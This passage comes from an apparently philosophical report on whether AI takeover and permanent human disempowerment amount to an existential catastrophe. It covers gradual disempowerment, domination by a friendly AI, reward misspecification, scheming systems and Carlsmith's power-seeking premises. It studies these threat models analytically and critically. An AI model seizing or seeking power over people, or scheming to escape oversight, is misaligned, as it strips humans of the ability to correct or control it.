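| Incapacitation | The same, and probably broad goals | Broad goals, or a great many systems with modest ones |
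| Disenfranchisement | The same, and almost certainly broad goals | Broad goals that take vast resources to achieve |

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than humans and have unlimited ambitions, but he considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. These claims concern only whether humans would lose power, and he mostly leaves open whether that would be undesirable.

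### The comparison with chimpanzees

This report has so far defined permanent disempowerment as humanity never again being able to determine its own future, which is essentially Dung's definition. He compares people who survived disempowerment to chimpanzees, whose existence and way of life depend on what humans want, and who have little or no influence on that. He also points out that gorillas became rare because people wanted space to live in and took over the gorillas' habitat, not because making them rare was ever an ultimate aim.

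The comparison with chimpanzees combines two conditions that Bales separates, having no influence over civilisation and having somebody else decide how you live. In the Milky Way case, humans have lost nearly all influence over civilisation as a whole, but nobody else decides how they live on Earth, so they are largely disenfranchised without being much like chimpanzees. It isn't clear whether these humans meet Dung's definition, because "its own future" could mean the future of human society on Earth or everything that humanity might have done across the galaxy.

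Bales acknowledges that some people would not call the Milky Way case disempowerment. He finds it hard to separate what the word means from how bad the situation is, and thinks the word is more reasonable the more undesirable the situation is. This may be how people talk, but it is a problem for a descriptive definition of existential catastrophe. If we have to decide how bad the Milky Way case is before we can call it disempowerment, the definition is evaluative. It would be better to specify how much influence humans must lose, and over what, before asking whether the loss is bad.

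We also can't infer much about welfare from the chimpanzees. Some live in excellent sanctuaries and some in cramped cages, and none of them chooses where. Dung expects disempowerment by AI to take the form of extinction, so the quality of life afterwards matters less to his argument than to ours.

### Unused and exercised power

For Dung, humans are disempowered only if AI systems actually exert their power over them, not if the systems merely could. Bales notes that on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, the ability to control people is enough for domination. Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems use this ability, partly because it seems easier to tell whether they would have it. If AI systems controlled the armed forces and the economy, they could plausibly control people whenever they liked, unless some of the systems set up safeguards to protect us.

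Suppose AI systems could overrule every parliament on Earth but never do. On Pettit's account, they dominate us as soon as they acquire this ability. On Dung's account, humanity is not disempowered, because parliaments still make the decisions. The wording of his definition alone could support either answer, since people are determining their future, but only as long as the AI systems let them.

Dung's requirement seems preferable for judging existential catastrophes, because unused power greatly increases the risk of losing the future, but the future isn't lost yet. However, someone who thinks that living at another's mercy is bad in itself will count something as already lost.

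The number of times that AI systems intervene is a poor measure of how much power people have lost, because rulers can exercise power without using force. The rulers of the comfortable humans may never have to arrest anyone, since everybody knows that resistance is hopeless. Or they may interfere only to prevent people from building rival AI systems. Bales compares restrictions of this kind to the ones governments already place on dangerous technologies. A single rule might barely affect daily life, but if it prevented anyone from ever challenging an AI system's control of civilisation, humanity would still be disenfranchised.

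### Gradual loss and willing handover

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a new class of scenarios in which humans lose power gradually, whereas in older accounts AI systems seize control rapidly. The best known of these gradual scenarios comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to take it. Companies would hand decisions to AI systems because any company that kept humans in charge would fall behind its competitors.

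Permanent human disempowerment and AI takeover are not interchangeable terms. A takeover in Bales's sense requires AI systems to actively seize power, but humans could be permanently disempowered without that happening. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans can lose control without AI systems gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. If automated markets, courts and power grids became so entangled that nobody could direct them, humans would have lost control without anything else gaining it.

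"Gradual disempowerment" is itself ambiguous. Kulveit and colleagues separate two results of an economy that depends less and less on human work:

- **Relative disempowerment:** People remain well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have a shrinking share of economic influence.
- **Absolute disempowerment:** People struggle to meet even their basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

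Relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment resembles incapacitation. Humans who remain comfortable are disempowered only in the relative sense, so we can't judge whether their situation would be a catastrophe from evidence that AI might make food or energy unaffordable.

Whether people gave up power willingly is separate from how fast they lost it. A country could lose power in an afternoon by surrendering in a war or by voting to let an AI system govern it. Consent can make power legitimate, so people who freely chose AI rule might not be dominated, but they could still be disenfranchised. If humanity voted to give up all its power permanently, it would have no more influence afterwards than if it had been conquered.

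Consent is also harder to identify in a gradual handover. Each company might freely choose to automate one more decision without anyone agreeing to the combined result. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually be replaced by those who don't, which makes later choices less free than earlier ones. Later generations would also have to live with the result without having agreed to it.

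Humans routinely delegate decisions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they can keep meaningful influence over a system without supervising every action or understanding every part of it. They do need a practical ability to challenge decisions, change objectives and revise the arrangement. A town that lets an AI system run its buses still has control of them if it can go back to human planners next year. But if the council keeps its formal authority and no longer has anyone who could run the buses, it may have lost more control than it realises.

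### All humans, or all but a few

In Bales's sense, humanity is not disenfranchised if a single human dictator determines the course of civilisation on a whim, because a human still plays the central role. Nor is it disenfranchised if, as in Bostrom's scenario, a small group uses the first superintelligence to take over the world, although everyone else may be in exactly the same position as the comfortable humans.

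This is a reasonable way to isolate what is special about AI takeover, but people who worry about disempowerment because they value self-government would hardly be reassured that a dictator was human. Carlsmith's premise fits their concern better because it applies when nearly all humans have lost their influence. It also covers a case in which AI systems run everything but let one person name new planets. A definition that required *every* human to lose *all* influence would exclude that case.

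*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests a way to distinguish such cases. It holds that control always belongs to somebody in particular and exists at a certain level. In the same situation, one group can be in control while another has lost it, and people who lose control of smaller matters may keep it over larger ones. The comfortable humans are in the opposite position, since they control what they have for dinner but not what happens to the galaxy. So when somebody claims that humans have lost control, we should ask which humans have lost it and what they no longer control.

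### Permanent, or merely long

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost, for good, any realistic means of restoring their influence. If people have failed to regain control after five hundred years, that is some evidence that they never will, but it isn't proof.

Bales describes one way disempowerment might be temporary. An AI system passing through the Goldilocks zone might control people while they were still useful or dangerous to it, then become so capable that it had no reason to keep controlling them. It might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow.

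Humans could lack any "means of restoring" control without having lost it permanently. A prisoner serving a life sentence might receive a pardon even though he has no means of bringing it about, and AI systems might likewise return control to humans who had no way to regain it themselves. If there were a fair chance of this, it would be premature to call the disempowerment permanent. It seems best to reserve "permanent" for cases in which control is extremely unlikely to return by any route, which is what lock-in means. How unlikely is a matter of choice, but if we required certainty, hardly any disempowerment short of extinction would qualify.

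### Has humanity ever determined its own future?

Dung's definition seems to assume that humanity can determine its own future now. The engineer Edward Lee denies this in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), arguing that we are not losing control of technology, because "we never had control". He finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He also thinks that engineers have much less control over what they make than they suppose, because technology develops more by a kind of evolution than by design. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, for whom the sea in a sense designs the fishing boats of Brittany, since builders copy the boats that come back and the bad ones sink before anyone can copy them.

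If Lee is right and "determine" means making and carrying out a plan for the whole of civilisation, the definition would be useless, because humanity has always been disempowered and AI systems can't take away an ability we never had.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* agrees with part of this. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It observes that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that humanity's goals emerge from billions of people interacting through culture, markets and institutions. The paper still considers humanity to have been largely "in the driver's seat" throughout history. Sometimes humanity has even acted much like a single agent. For example, people noticed that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning the ozone layer and banned them, and the layer is gradually recovering.

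Cases like the ozone layer are rare, but humans also influence civilisation in a less deliberate way. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because many farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because customers have money and want coffee. Nobody directs the whole process, but it depends on people at every stage, and if everyone gave up coffee the plantations would close. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Even the cruellest governments have needed people to work and fight for them, which limited how far they could ignore people's needs.

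This suggests a more modest account of what humanity could lose, on which humans are disenfranchised when the course of civilisation no longer depends much on what they want or do. Bales's wording fits this account, since he speaks of losing *whatever* influence we would otherwise have, which needn't amount to control. Even Lee believes that we can nudge technology through education, incentives and penalties, and notes that gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. The comfortable humans can't nudge anything that matters, since the galaxy would be run the same way even if they all wanted it changed.

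One weakness of the account is that AI systems might also shape what people want. Civilisation could then follow human wishes closely even though AI systems determined them. Bales doesn't classify this as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues. Milder versions already exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Parents, priests and advertisers have always influenced what people want, so such influence alone can't amount to disempowerment. It would have to be so thorough that people's wishes no longer independently limited what the AI systems did.

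Later generations might also become better at making decisions together. Treaties and the United Nations' development goals are slow and imperfect attempts to do so. Permanent disempowerment would remove the chance to improve, along with the influence people have now, so somebody who agrees with Lee about the past can still think humanity has something to lose.

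## Judging whether disempowerment loses enough value

Permanent disempowerment would take something from humanity, but under an evaluative definition it also has to take enough. Suppose that a human-led future would be worth 100, that an AI-run future with comfortable humans in it would be worth 40, and that extinction would be worth 0. A takeover then destroys 60% of the value, which makes it an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. (These figures compare the takeover with a future in which no takeover happens, so it doesn't matter how likely people thought it was beforehand.)

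If extinction is worth 0, the verdict depends only on how much the AI-run future is worth relative to the human-led one. Disempowerment meets the 50% threshold if the AI-run future is worth less than half as much, and the 90% threshold if it is worth less than a tenth as much. To call disempowerment an existential catastrophe under the stricter threshold, one therefore needs a reason to expect AI rulers to create very little of the value humans would have created.

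### Goals unrelated to human values

The usual reason is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. As Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom's case for the thesis treats intelligence as skill at finding the best means to an end. Having this skill doesn't determine which end to pursue. A mother who wants her small son to beat her at chess has to recognise good moves just as well as one who wants to win. Similarly, a system could be brilliant at achieving its final goal even if that goal is only to complete as many sudoku puzzles as possible.

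The thesis implies only that such a system could exist. To expect one, we also need a reason to think that developers might create it without meaning to. Bales and his co-authors describe two ways this could happen, both of which researchers have seen on a small scale:

- **Reward misspecification:** Developers accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. One system was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but its designers rewarded it for scoring points, so it steered in circles and collected points for ever.
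- **Goal misgeneralisation:** A system learns something useful in training that becomes useless elsewhere. Another system learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and it went on collecting them in places where there were no monsters.

If a system with a goal like this ran civilisation, it might turn whole galaxies into the equivalent of surplus shields. Good lives require many conditions to be met, so a system that didn't aim to create them would probably produce few. On the total view, the happiness of the humans left on Earth would hardly affect the overall value.

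The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that AI systems won't have arbitrary goals, because human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues accept that the goals future systems will actually have are what matter, and think that arguments about power-seeking AI should pay more attention to them. But the boat and the shields show that a goal can be far from random and still be worthless. Training strongly constrained both systems, and neither ended up with the goal its designers intended.

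The argument is harder to apply when the humans are comfortable. Rulers who cared only about sudoku would have no obvious reason to keep people healthy to the age of 150, so rulers who do this probably care about people at least a little, and perhaps about other things we value. This is some evidence that they would run the galaxy well. However, Bales mentions the possibility that training will give systems restrictions on how they may pursue their goals, instead of goals we would share. A system that had learned never to harm humans, and otherwise wanted only sudoku, would leave people in comfort and fill the rest of the universe with puzzles.

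### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Rulers who shared all our values might also waste most of the future if they could never change their minds. Many thoughtful people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery. If they had made their moral views permanent, slavery would still be accepted today. It would be surprising if our generation were the first to make no serious moral mistakes.

Some mistakes could lose an enormous amount of value without involving any cruelty. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in the essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. It compares the total view with critical-level theories, on which adding a happy life makes the world better only if that life is happy enough. In the invented figures below, the critical level is 5, so each life contributes its welfare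 minus 5.

| Theory | Value of 10,000 lives with welfare of 2 | Value of 10 lives with welfare of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 20,000 | 200 |
| Critical-level theory | −30,000 | 150 |

If the total view is correct, rulers who believed the critical-level theory and chose the small world would achieve 1% of the value they could have. If the critical-level theory is correct, rulers who believed the total view and chose the large world would make things worse than if nobody existed. Philosophers who have spent their careers on this question still disagree, so anyone who permanently settled on an answer today would be taking a huge risk.

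This is a reason to fear fixed values, though, rather than AI rule as such. Bentham's Bulldog also worries about AI systems locking in the moral beliefs of the 21st century, but concludes that we should deliberately hand most high-stakes decisions to systems that change their priorities in response to moral argument. People aren't very good at this. They seldom defer to experts on moral questions, and they often do things they believe to be wrong. If future humans learned that they ought to do something most of them disliked, they might well not do it.

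The proposal has demanding conditions, however. Before the handover, we should have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values but stable enough not to do so for bad reasons, and they should already have made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company. Systems that seized power would plainly have failed the first condition. So the essay's argument may show that a careful, willing handover would not be a catastrophe, but it gives little reason to think the same of a takeover.

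Even a system that seemed wise at the handover might later reason its way to something terrible. While humans keep power, they can notice this and intervene, but after the handover only the system could correct itself. How much we lose by this depends on how well the system reflects compared with us. If its values never change, we may lose nearly everything, but if it is better at finding its own mistakes than we are at finding ours, we may lose nothing.

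### Life under a kind ruler

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets would be disastrous however kind our owners were. Many people who fear superintelligent AI are trying to work out how to make it friendly to humans, but Sparrow thinks we would be its slaves even if they succeeded.

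His argument relies on Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to consider the other's interests, as the other sees them. A speed limit that voters could repeal isn't arbitrary in this sense. A dog that is allowed to roam the house is still dominated, because its owner could shut the door at any moment.

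Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when this was good for us, but then it would be a benevolent dictator, and we would do as we liked only because it let us. It might ask us what we wanted and carry out our decisions, much as a civil service works for a parliament. Sparrow replies that a government must do more than listen to its citizens. It must be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who reject its reasons can stop it, if necessary by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

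Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate us even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us, because it could still harm us if it did want to. To keep us free, the designers would have to make it *impossible* for the system to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with such a limit would be a real agent. Fixing the system's idea of our interests would also be dangerous, since our own idea of them might change.

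He adds Pettit's test of a free society, which is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. People living with a superintelligence would have strong reason to flatter it, just as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that every step of this argument applies equally to God. A perfectly good God would interfere only for the best and might consult us first, but we could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope this, but anyone who wants God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free.

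To support this, Luck describes a future in which a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent. People grow afraid of losing their luxuries and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If the AI cannot act against human wishes, they destroy or enslave all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. The second future seems clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free, that is, as free as we can be while something good enough could still stop us when it was right to do so. Parents have this kind of power over children, who would be worse off if their parents had no such power.

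The comparison with parents is limited, because children eventually become independent and the comfortable humans never will. Luck doesn't claim that adults need the kind of protection children do, and isn't confident that a real AI system would be the right kind of ruler. But the alien example shows that domination can be worth accepting if the alternative is bad enough.

None of this establishes how bad domination is compared with extinction. Sparrow doesn't need that comparison to argue that we have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Luck explains why with an analogy to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home without asking about the odds of a crash. Such a hijacking would still be much better than a crash, so we could agree with Sparrow that nobody should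 build a superintelligence but deny that life under a friendly one would be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose that the comfortable humans keep everything worth having except freedom from domination, and that we care only about humans. Then they have lost more than half the value of their future only if this freedom is worth more than everything else in their lives combined, and more than 90% only if it is worth more than nine times as much. A few people may value freedom that highly. Some have died for it, though often so that others could live with it. But most people in history had no say in who ruled them, and we don't usually think their lives were worth only a tenth as much as a free person's. The permanence of the domination makes the total loss much larger, but not the share of value lost, because extinction would be permanent too.

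Being ruled is also risky in practice because the ruler might change. Bales points out that disenfranchisement removes one of our protections against extinction, which is that people who care whether humanity survives now make many important decisions. Suppose that kind AI rule would be worth 90 if it lasted, but that there was an even chance of the rulers losing interest in us early on and letting us die out. Its expected value would then be 45, so more than half the value would be lost. Sparrow would say that we are unfree even if the rulers stayed kind forever, but the chance that they won't may matter more for this calculation.

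Sparrow's argument can also count against human rule if we apply it impartially. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there could eventually be billions of times more digital minds than humans, and that without a handover they might well have no political rights. If those minds could be harmed and could not resist us, we would dominate them on Pettit's account. Sparrow also sees a "profound tension" between the freedom of AI systems and our own. Someone who objects to domination regardless of who suffers it should therefore compare how many beings would be dominated in each future, and the comparison might not favour human rule.

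### Would capable minds agree about morality?

The argument from unrelated goals fails if very intelligent systems would tend to discover what is right and act on it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defend a view like this. According to Bales and colleagues, they accept that orthogonality may hold for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, meaning skill at finding means to an end. But they think an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence that let it reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep the goal it started with. The standard argument for AI risk would then rely on one kind of intelligence to explain why AI systems are dangerous and another to explain why their goals could be bad.

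A system may not need the richer kind of intelligence to take over. Bales and colleagues suggest that it only needs to be extremely good at tasks that bring power, such as developing weapons or making money on the stock market. Even that may not be necessary, because software is easy to copy and a very large number of moderately capable systems could take over by cooperating. They also doubt that general intelligence would make a system safe. Many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

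Knowing what is right also differs from caring about it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation to avoid it. If they are correct, a system that made moral judgments would care about morality to some extent. But a system could predict people's moral judgments without making any itself, and if it did make one, the motivation might be much weaker than its desire for something else.

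Coherence also doesn't guarantee goodness, since an egoist can be perfectly consistent. When people revise their values, they usually rely on other things they already care about, such as fairness or other people's pain. A system that had never cared about either might have no basis for revising its goals. And if a system thought seriously about ethics only after it had used up the nearby galaxies, it would be too late to use them better.

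So there is no good reason to count on convergence, but even a fairly small chance of it can matter to expected value. Suppose that AI rulers would do as well as humans if they converged on the moral truth and would achieve nothing otherwise. A 20% chance of convergence then gives AI rule an expected value of 20, compared with 100 for human rule. The loss is 80%, which is below the 90% threshold. Anyone who puts the chance above 10% cannot call the takeover an existential catastrophe by that standard, unless some of the other outcomes would be worse than extinction.

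If AI systems did discover the moral truth, we might not like it. They might find that Shiller was right about who could make the best use of our resources, and an impartial judge would then have to call our disempowerment an improvement.

### Lives and projects of misaligned AI systems

The orthogonality thesis concerns the goals of AI systems, not what their lives would be like. A system could have an entirely pointless goal and enjoy every minute of pursuing it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that people are picturing the paperclip maximiser, partly because of a poll he ran on Twitter. The poll is weak evidence, but the picture does combine two assumptions that we should keep separate: that the system's goal is worthless, and that nobody in its world has a life worth living.

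Such a world could have value in several ways. The ruling systems might be conscious and flourish. They might create enormous numbers of other minds to work for them, and these might flourish too. Or the rulers might have projects we could recognise as worthwhile even if we wouldn't have chosen them, such as mathematics pursued for its own sake or music that no human can hear. On theories that value getting what you want, a successful paperclip maximiser might have a good life even if it felt nothing.

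We don't know whether any of these systems would be conscious. If they were, their lives might be bad, because pain could be an efficient way of making workers avoid damage, and rulers who were indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder method. Any happiness would also be a by-product. A firm that cares only about profit may have cheerful staff, but it hires only as many people as it needs, even if others would enjoy the work. An AI civilisation that cared only about its own goal would likewise create happy minds only when they served that goal, so it would probably contain far less happiness than a civilisation that wanted its members to be happy.

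That comparison assumes that humans would try to fill the future with good lives. But people don't devote most of their resources to this today, and they have often made others suffer when it was convenient, as factory farming shows. Barnett's post quotes Christiano's observation that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants. Christiano resists that feeling, but someone who agrees with him can still doubt that human descendants would do much better. If a future run by misaligned AI would be worth 10 and a human-led one would be worth 15, disempowerment would lose only a third of the future's value.

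### How good would a human-led future be?

So far, we have mostly assumed that the human-led future is worth 100, but changing that figure can change the verdict even if the AI-run future stays the same. In every row below, the AI-run future with comfortable humans is worth 40 and extinction is worth 0.

| Value of the human-led future | Share lost in a takeover | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
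|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 50 | 20% | No | No |
| 40 | 0% | No | No |
| 20 | None, since the value doubles | No | No |

Life for the comfortable humans is the same in all five rows. In the last row, the takeover adds as much value as the entire human-led future would have had, so it counts as an existential *eucatastrophe* on Greaves's definition. Two people could agree about what AI systems would do and still disagree about whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because one expects a human-led future to be more valuable.

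*Better Futures*, a series of essays by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), gives a reason to doubt whether the human-led figure should be high. As Bentham's Bulldog summarises it, much of the expected value of the future lies in a narrow range of worlds close to the best possible one. A civilisation can be free, rich and peaceful and still fall far short of that range, because a wrong answer to any of several difficult moral questions would lose nearly all of that value. One of these questions is population ethics, as in the table of small and large worlds above.

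Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of world. In an optimal world, people or AI systems use resources according to the correct values. In a compromise world, they use resources in a way that does reasonably well by all plausible moral views. In an unguided world, they follow no particular moral view, much as we do now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The unguided world, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, would then have less than a hundredth of the value of the optimal one.

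These are guesses, and they assume that value keeps increasing with the number of good lives. Somebody who thinks a free and happy civilisation of ten billion people has already achieved most of what is worth achieving would reject them. *Better Futures* also gives only limited support to the claim that we would lose little in a takeover. Suppose that, without a takeover, there is a 10% chance that humans eventually reach an optimal world, perhaps by handing over to wise and well-tested AI systems, and a 90% chance of an unguided world worth 1. The expected value is

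$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$$

If the systems that take over would certainly produce an unguided world, expected value falls to 1, a loss of 91%. This is an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold, although humans would probably have wasted the future anyway. If the new rulers had a 5% chance of reaching the optimal world themselves, expected value would be 5.95 and the loss only 45%. When nearly all the value lies in the best futures, the loss depends mainly on how likely humans and the new rulers each are to reach one, and hardly at all on the value of a typical human-led future.

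Christiano argues in favour of humans that they keep the option to hand control to AI later, but people may never use that option. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans have only a limited share of each virtue, while developers could in principle give AI systems as much as they liked. He adds that today's AI models are already friendlier and more reflective than most people. That second claim is about how the models behave now, and friendly behaviour is weaker evidence of what a system would do once nobody could stop it.

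We also can't assume that what humans want is a good guide to what is valuable. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it far from obvious that developers should align AI systems with human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. If they are right, a system that pursued human preferences might also produce a poor future, so the fact that a system was misaligned would be weaker evidence than it seems of how much value was lost.

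Some people think a human-led future would be worse than none. Greaves mentions those who believe that the harm we do to other animals outweighs the good in our own lives, and those who give preventing suffering a very strong priority over creating happiness. They can't use extinction as the benchmark, but she expects they would still want to call some events, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, existential catastrophes. If the harm to animals is the problem, she suggests setting the benchmark by the value of human lives alone. By that measure, the comfortable humans' disempowerment loses only whatever value has gone from their own lives, plus the value of the lives of any people who would otherwise have existed.

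The test also distinguishes an AI takeover from a slow failure by humans. Greaves says it is natural to reserve the word "event" for things that happen, so founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not. By the same reasoning, if humans stayed in charge forever but never made the future very good, no existential catastrophe would have occurred. An AI takeover that led to an equally mediocre world might count as one if it destroyed a real chance of something better.

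### Six futures under three definitions

The table applies three definitions to six possible futures. "Extinction only" means humans die out early. "Permanent loss of human control" means no human will ever again have meaningful influence on how civilisation is run. "Large loss of expected value" means the event destroys more than half of the expected value at stake, counting the lives of humans and other sentient beings equally.

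| Future | Extinction only | Permanent loss of human control | Large loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, and the AI systems that remain feel nothing and create nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out, and AI systems with excellent lives flourish in their place | Yes | Yes | No, if the AI systems do roughly as well as humans would have |
| AI systems rule over comfortable humans | No | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
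| AI systems rule over miserable humans | No | Yes | Yes, unless other lives make up for it |
| Humans willingly and permanently hand over to AI systems | No | Yes | Depends on what the systems do |
| A human tyrant's regime rules everyone else for ever | No | No | Yes, if most people live badly |

The three definitions agree only about the first future. People who care about humans in particular would judge the second differently from people who care about good lives whoever has them. Someone who counted only human lives would change the last column to "yes", because all the value they count would be gone. Someone who defined extinction as the end of all intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, as Greaves does, would change the first column to "no".

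In the case of the comfortable humans, the definition based on control gives a firm answer because it does not depend on how well anyone lives. Under the definition based on expected value, their disempowerment is an existential catastrophe if the human-led future would have been worth 100, but not if it would have been worth 50. To settle this, we would need to know how AI systems would use the rest of the universe and how humans would have used it, and people who study the question disagree about both.

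The fourth future is much easier to judge because the people in it are miserable. If their lives are bad enough, this future is worse than extinction, and a definition that counts only extinction would leave out something worse than anything it includes. Many readers will find the qualification about other lives repugnant, because it means that an impartial judge who only adds up welfare would have to accept the permanent misery of every human if the AI systems were numerous and happy enough. Anyone who can't accept this has a reason to give extra weight to the worst off, or to humans.

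A willing handover meets the definition based on control if nobody can reverse it, however wise the new rulers are. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters let other people make decisions for them. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and a permanent handover rules that out. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving digital minds the vote, which is a less clear case. If they came to outnumber us a billion to one, every human would still have a vote, but humans would have almost no influence. One could see this as humanity losing control, or as an ordinary democracy in which humans had become a very small minority. The definition based on expected value avoids this problem because it depends on what the voters would do with the future.

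Permanent human tyranny is the only future in which surviving humans may suffer terribly but the definition based on control doesn't apply, because the tyrant is human. The definition would include this tyranny if it were amended to cover the disempowerment of *nearly all* humans, as Carlsmith's premise does. Without that amendment, the regime would count as an existential catastrophe once an AI system replaced the tyrant, even if the AI kept every law, prison and informer and nobody's daily life changed.

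## Checking an argument that AI will cause existential catastrophe

An argument that AI systems will take over doesn't by itself show that they will cause an existential catastrophe, because people could survive a takeover in very different conditions, and not every definition counts them all. To see whether an argument closes this gap, look for three things in order:

1. **The last event it establishes.** Ignore the title and the conclusion, and find the last thing that the evidence and reasoning show would happen. AI systems might become very powerful, take over, permanently disempower humanity, or kill everybody.
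2. **The definition of existential catastrophe.** It may be in the introduction, in a footnote or nowhere. If the writer gives none, look at how they use the term. Someone who says that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than almost anything else is treating it as something terrible.
3. **The premise that joins them.** If the last event is disempowerment and the definition is evaluative, the argument needs a value premise, which says that this disempowerment would be bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

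The events an argument describes often stop short of the catastrophe in its conclusion. Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without humans losing any. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the gradual route to permanent disempowerment into three transitions: people transfer important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful influence, and lose every realistic means of getting it back. Each transition needs its own evidence. If a study found that most banks let AI systems approve loans, it would support the first transition but provide very little evidence for the other two.

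What the joining premise has to say depends on the definition:

| Definition | What the argument needs after permanent disempowerment | What the conclusion tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of human control | Nothing | Humans will never run things again |
| Extinction | A reason to think that everybody dies | Humans will die out |
| A large enough loss of value | The value premise | The future will be much worse than it could have been |

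In the first row, the step holds by definition and needs no further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a definition of this kind. Bales and colleagues do something similar for the wider category of catastrophic risks, in which they include threats to human "existence, autonomy or potential". Such a definition is legitimate, but a conclusion that relies on it also applies to the comfortable humans, and we can't infer from it whether their situation is regrettable.

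### How the equivocation works

Trouble starts when a writer takes the free step and then treats the conclusion as if it came from the last row. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. AI systems will permanently disempower humanity.
2. Permanent human disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.
3. An existential catastrophe is about as bad as the early extinction of humanity, or worse.
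4. So AI systems will do something about as bad as driving humanity extinct, or worse.

If "existential catastrophe" means a permanent loss of control, line 2 is true by definition, and line 3 means that losing control permanently is about as bad as extinction. If it means an outcome about as bad as extinction, line 3 is true by definition, but line 2 now means that losing control permanently is that bad. The writer has to defend this claim under either definition.

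The mistake is easy to miss because hardly anybody sets the argument out in four lines. The definition may be on the first page, the case for a takeover in the middle and the comparison with extinction in the closing paragraph. A prosecutor would make the same mistake by proving that the defendant had killed somebody and then asking for the sentence for murder. The simplest way to catch the mistake is to replace the term with its definition wherever it appears and check that every sentence still has support.

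### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doesn't equivocate, because its last premise is the value premise. He first defines existential catastrophe in Ord's words, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Later he loosely explains it as an event after which the futures realistically open to humanity are worth far less. This definition is evaluative, so the value premise needs a defence.

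The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems have *advanced* capabilities: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out *plans*, and are *strategically* aware, meaning that they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. The table's short names for the six premises come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the premises above it are true.

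| By 2070 | Name | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
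| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and together do over $1 trillion of damage | Power-Seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
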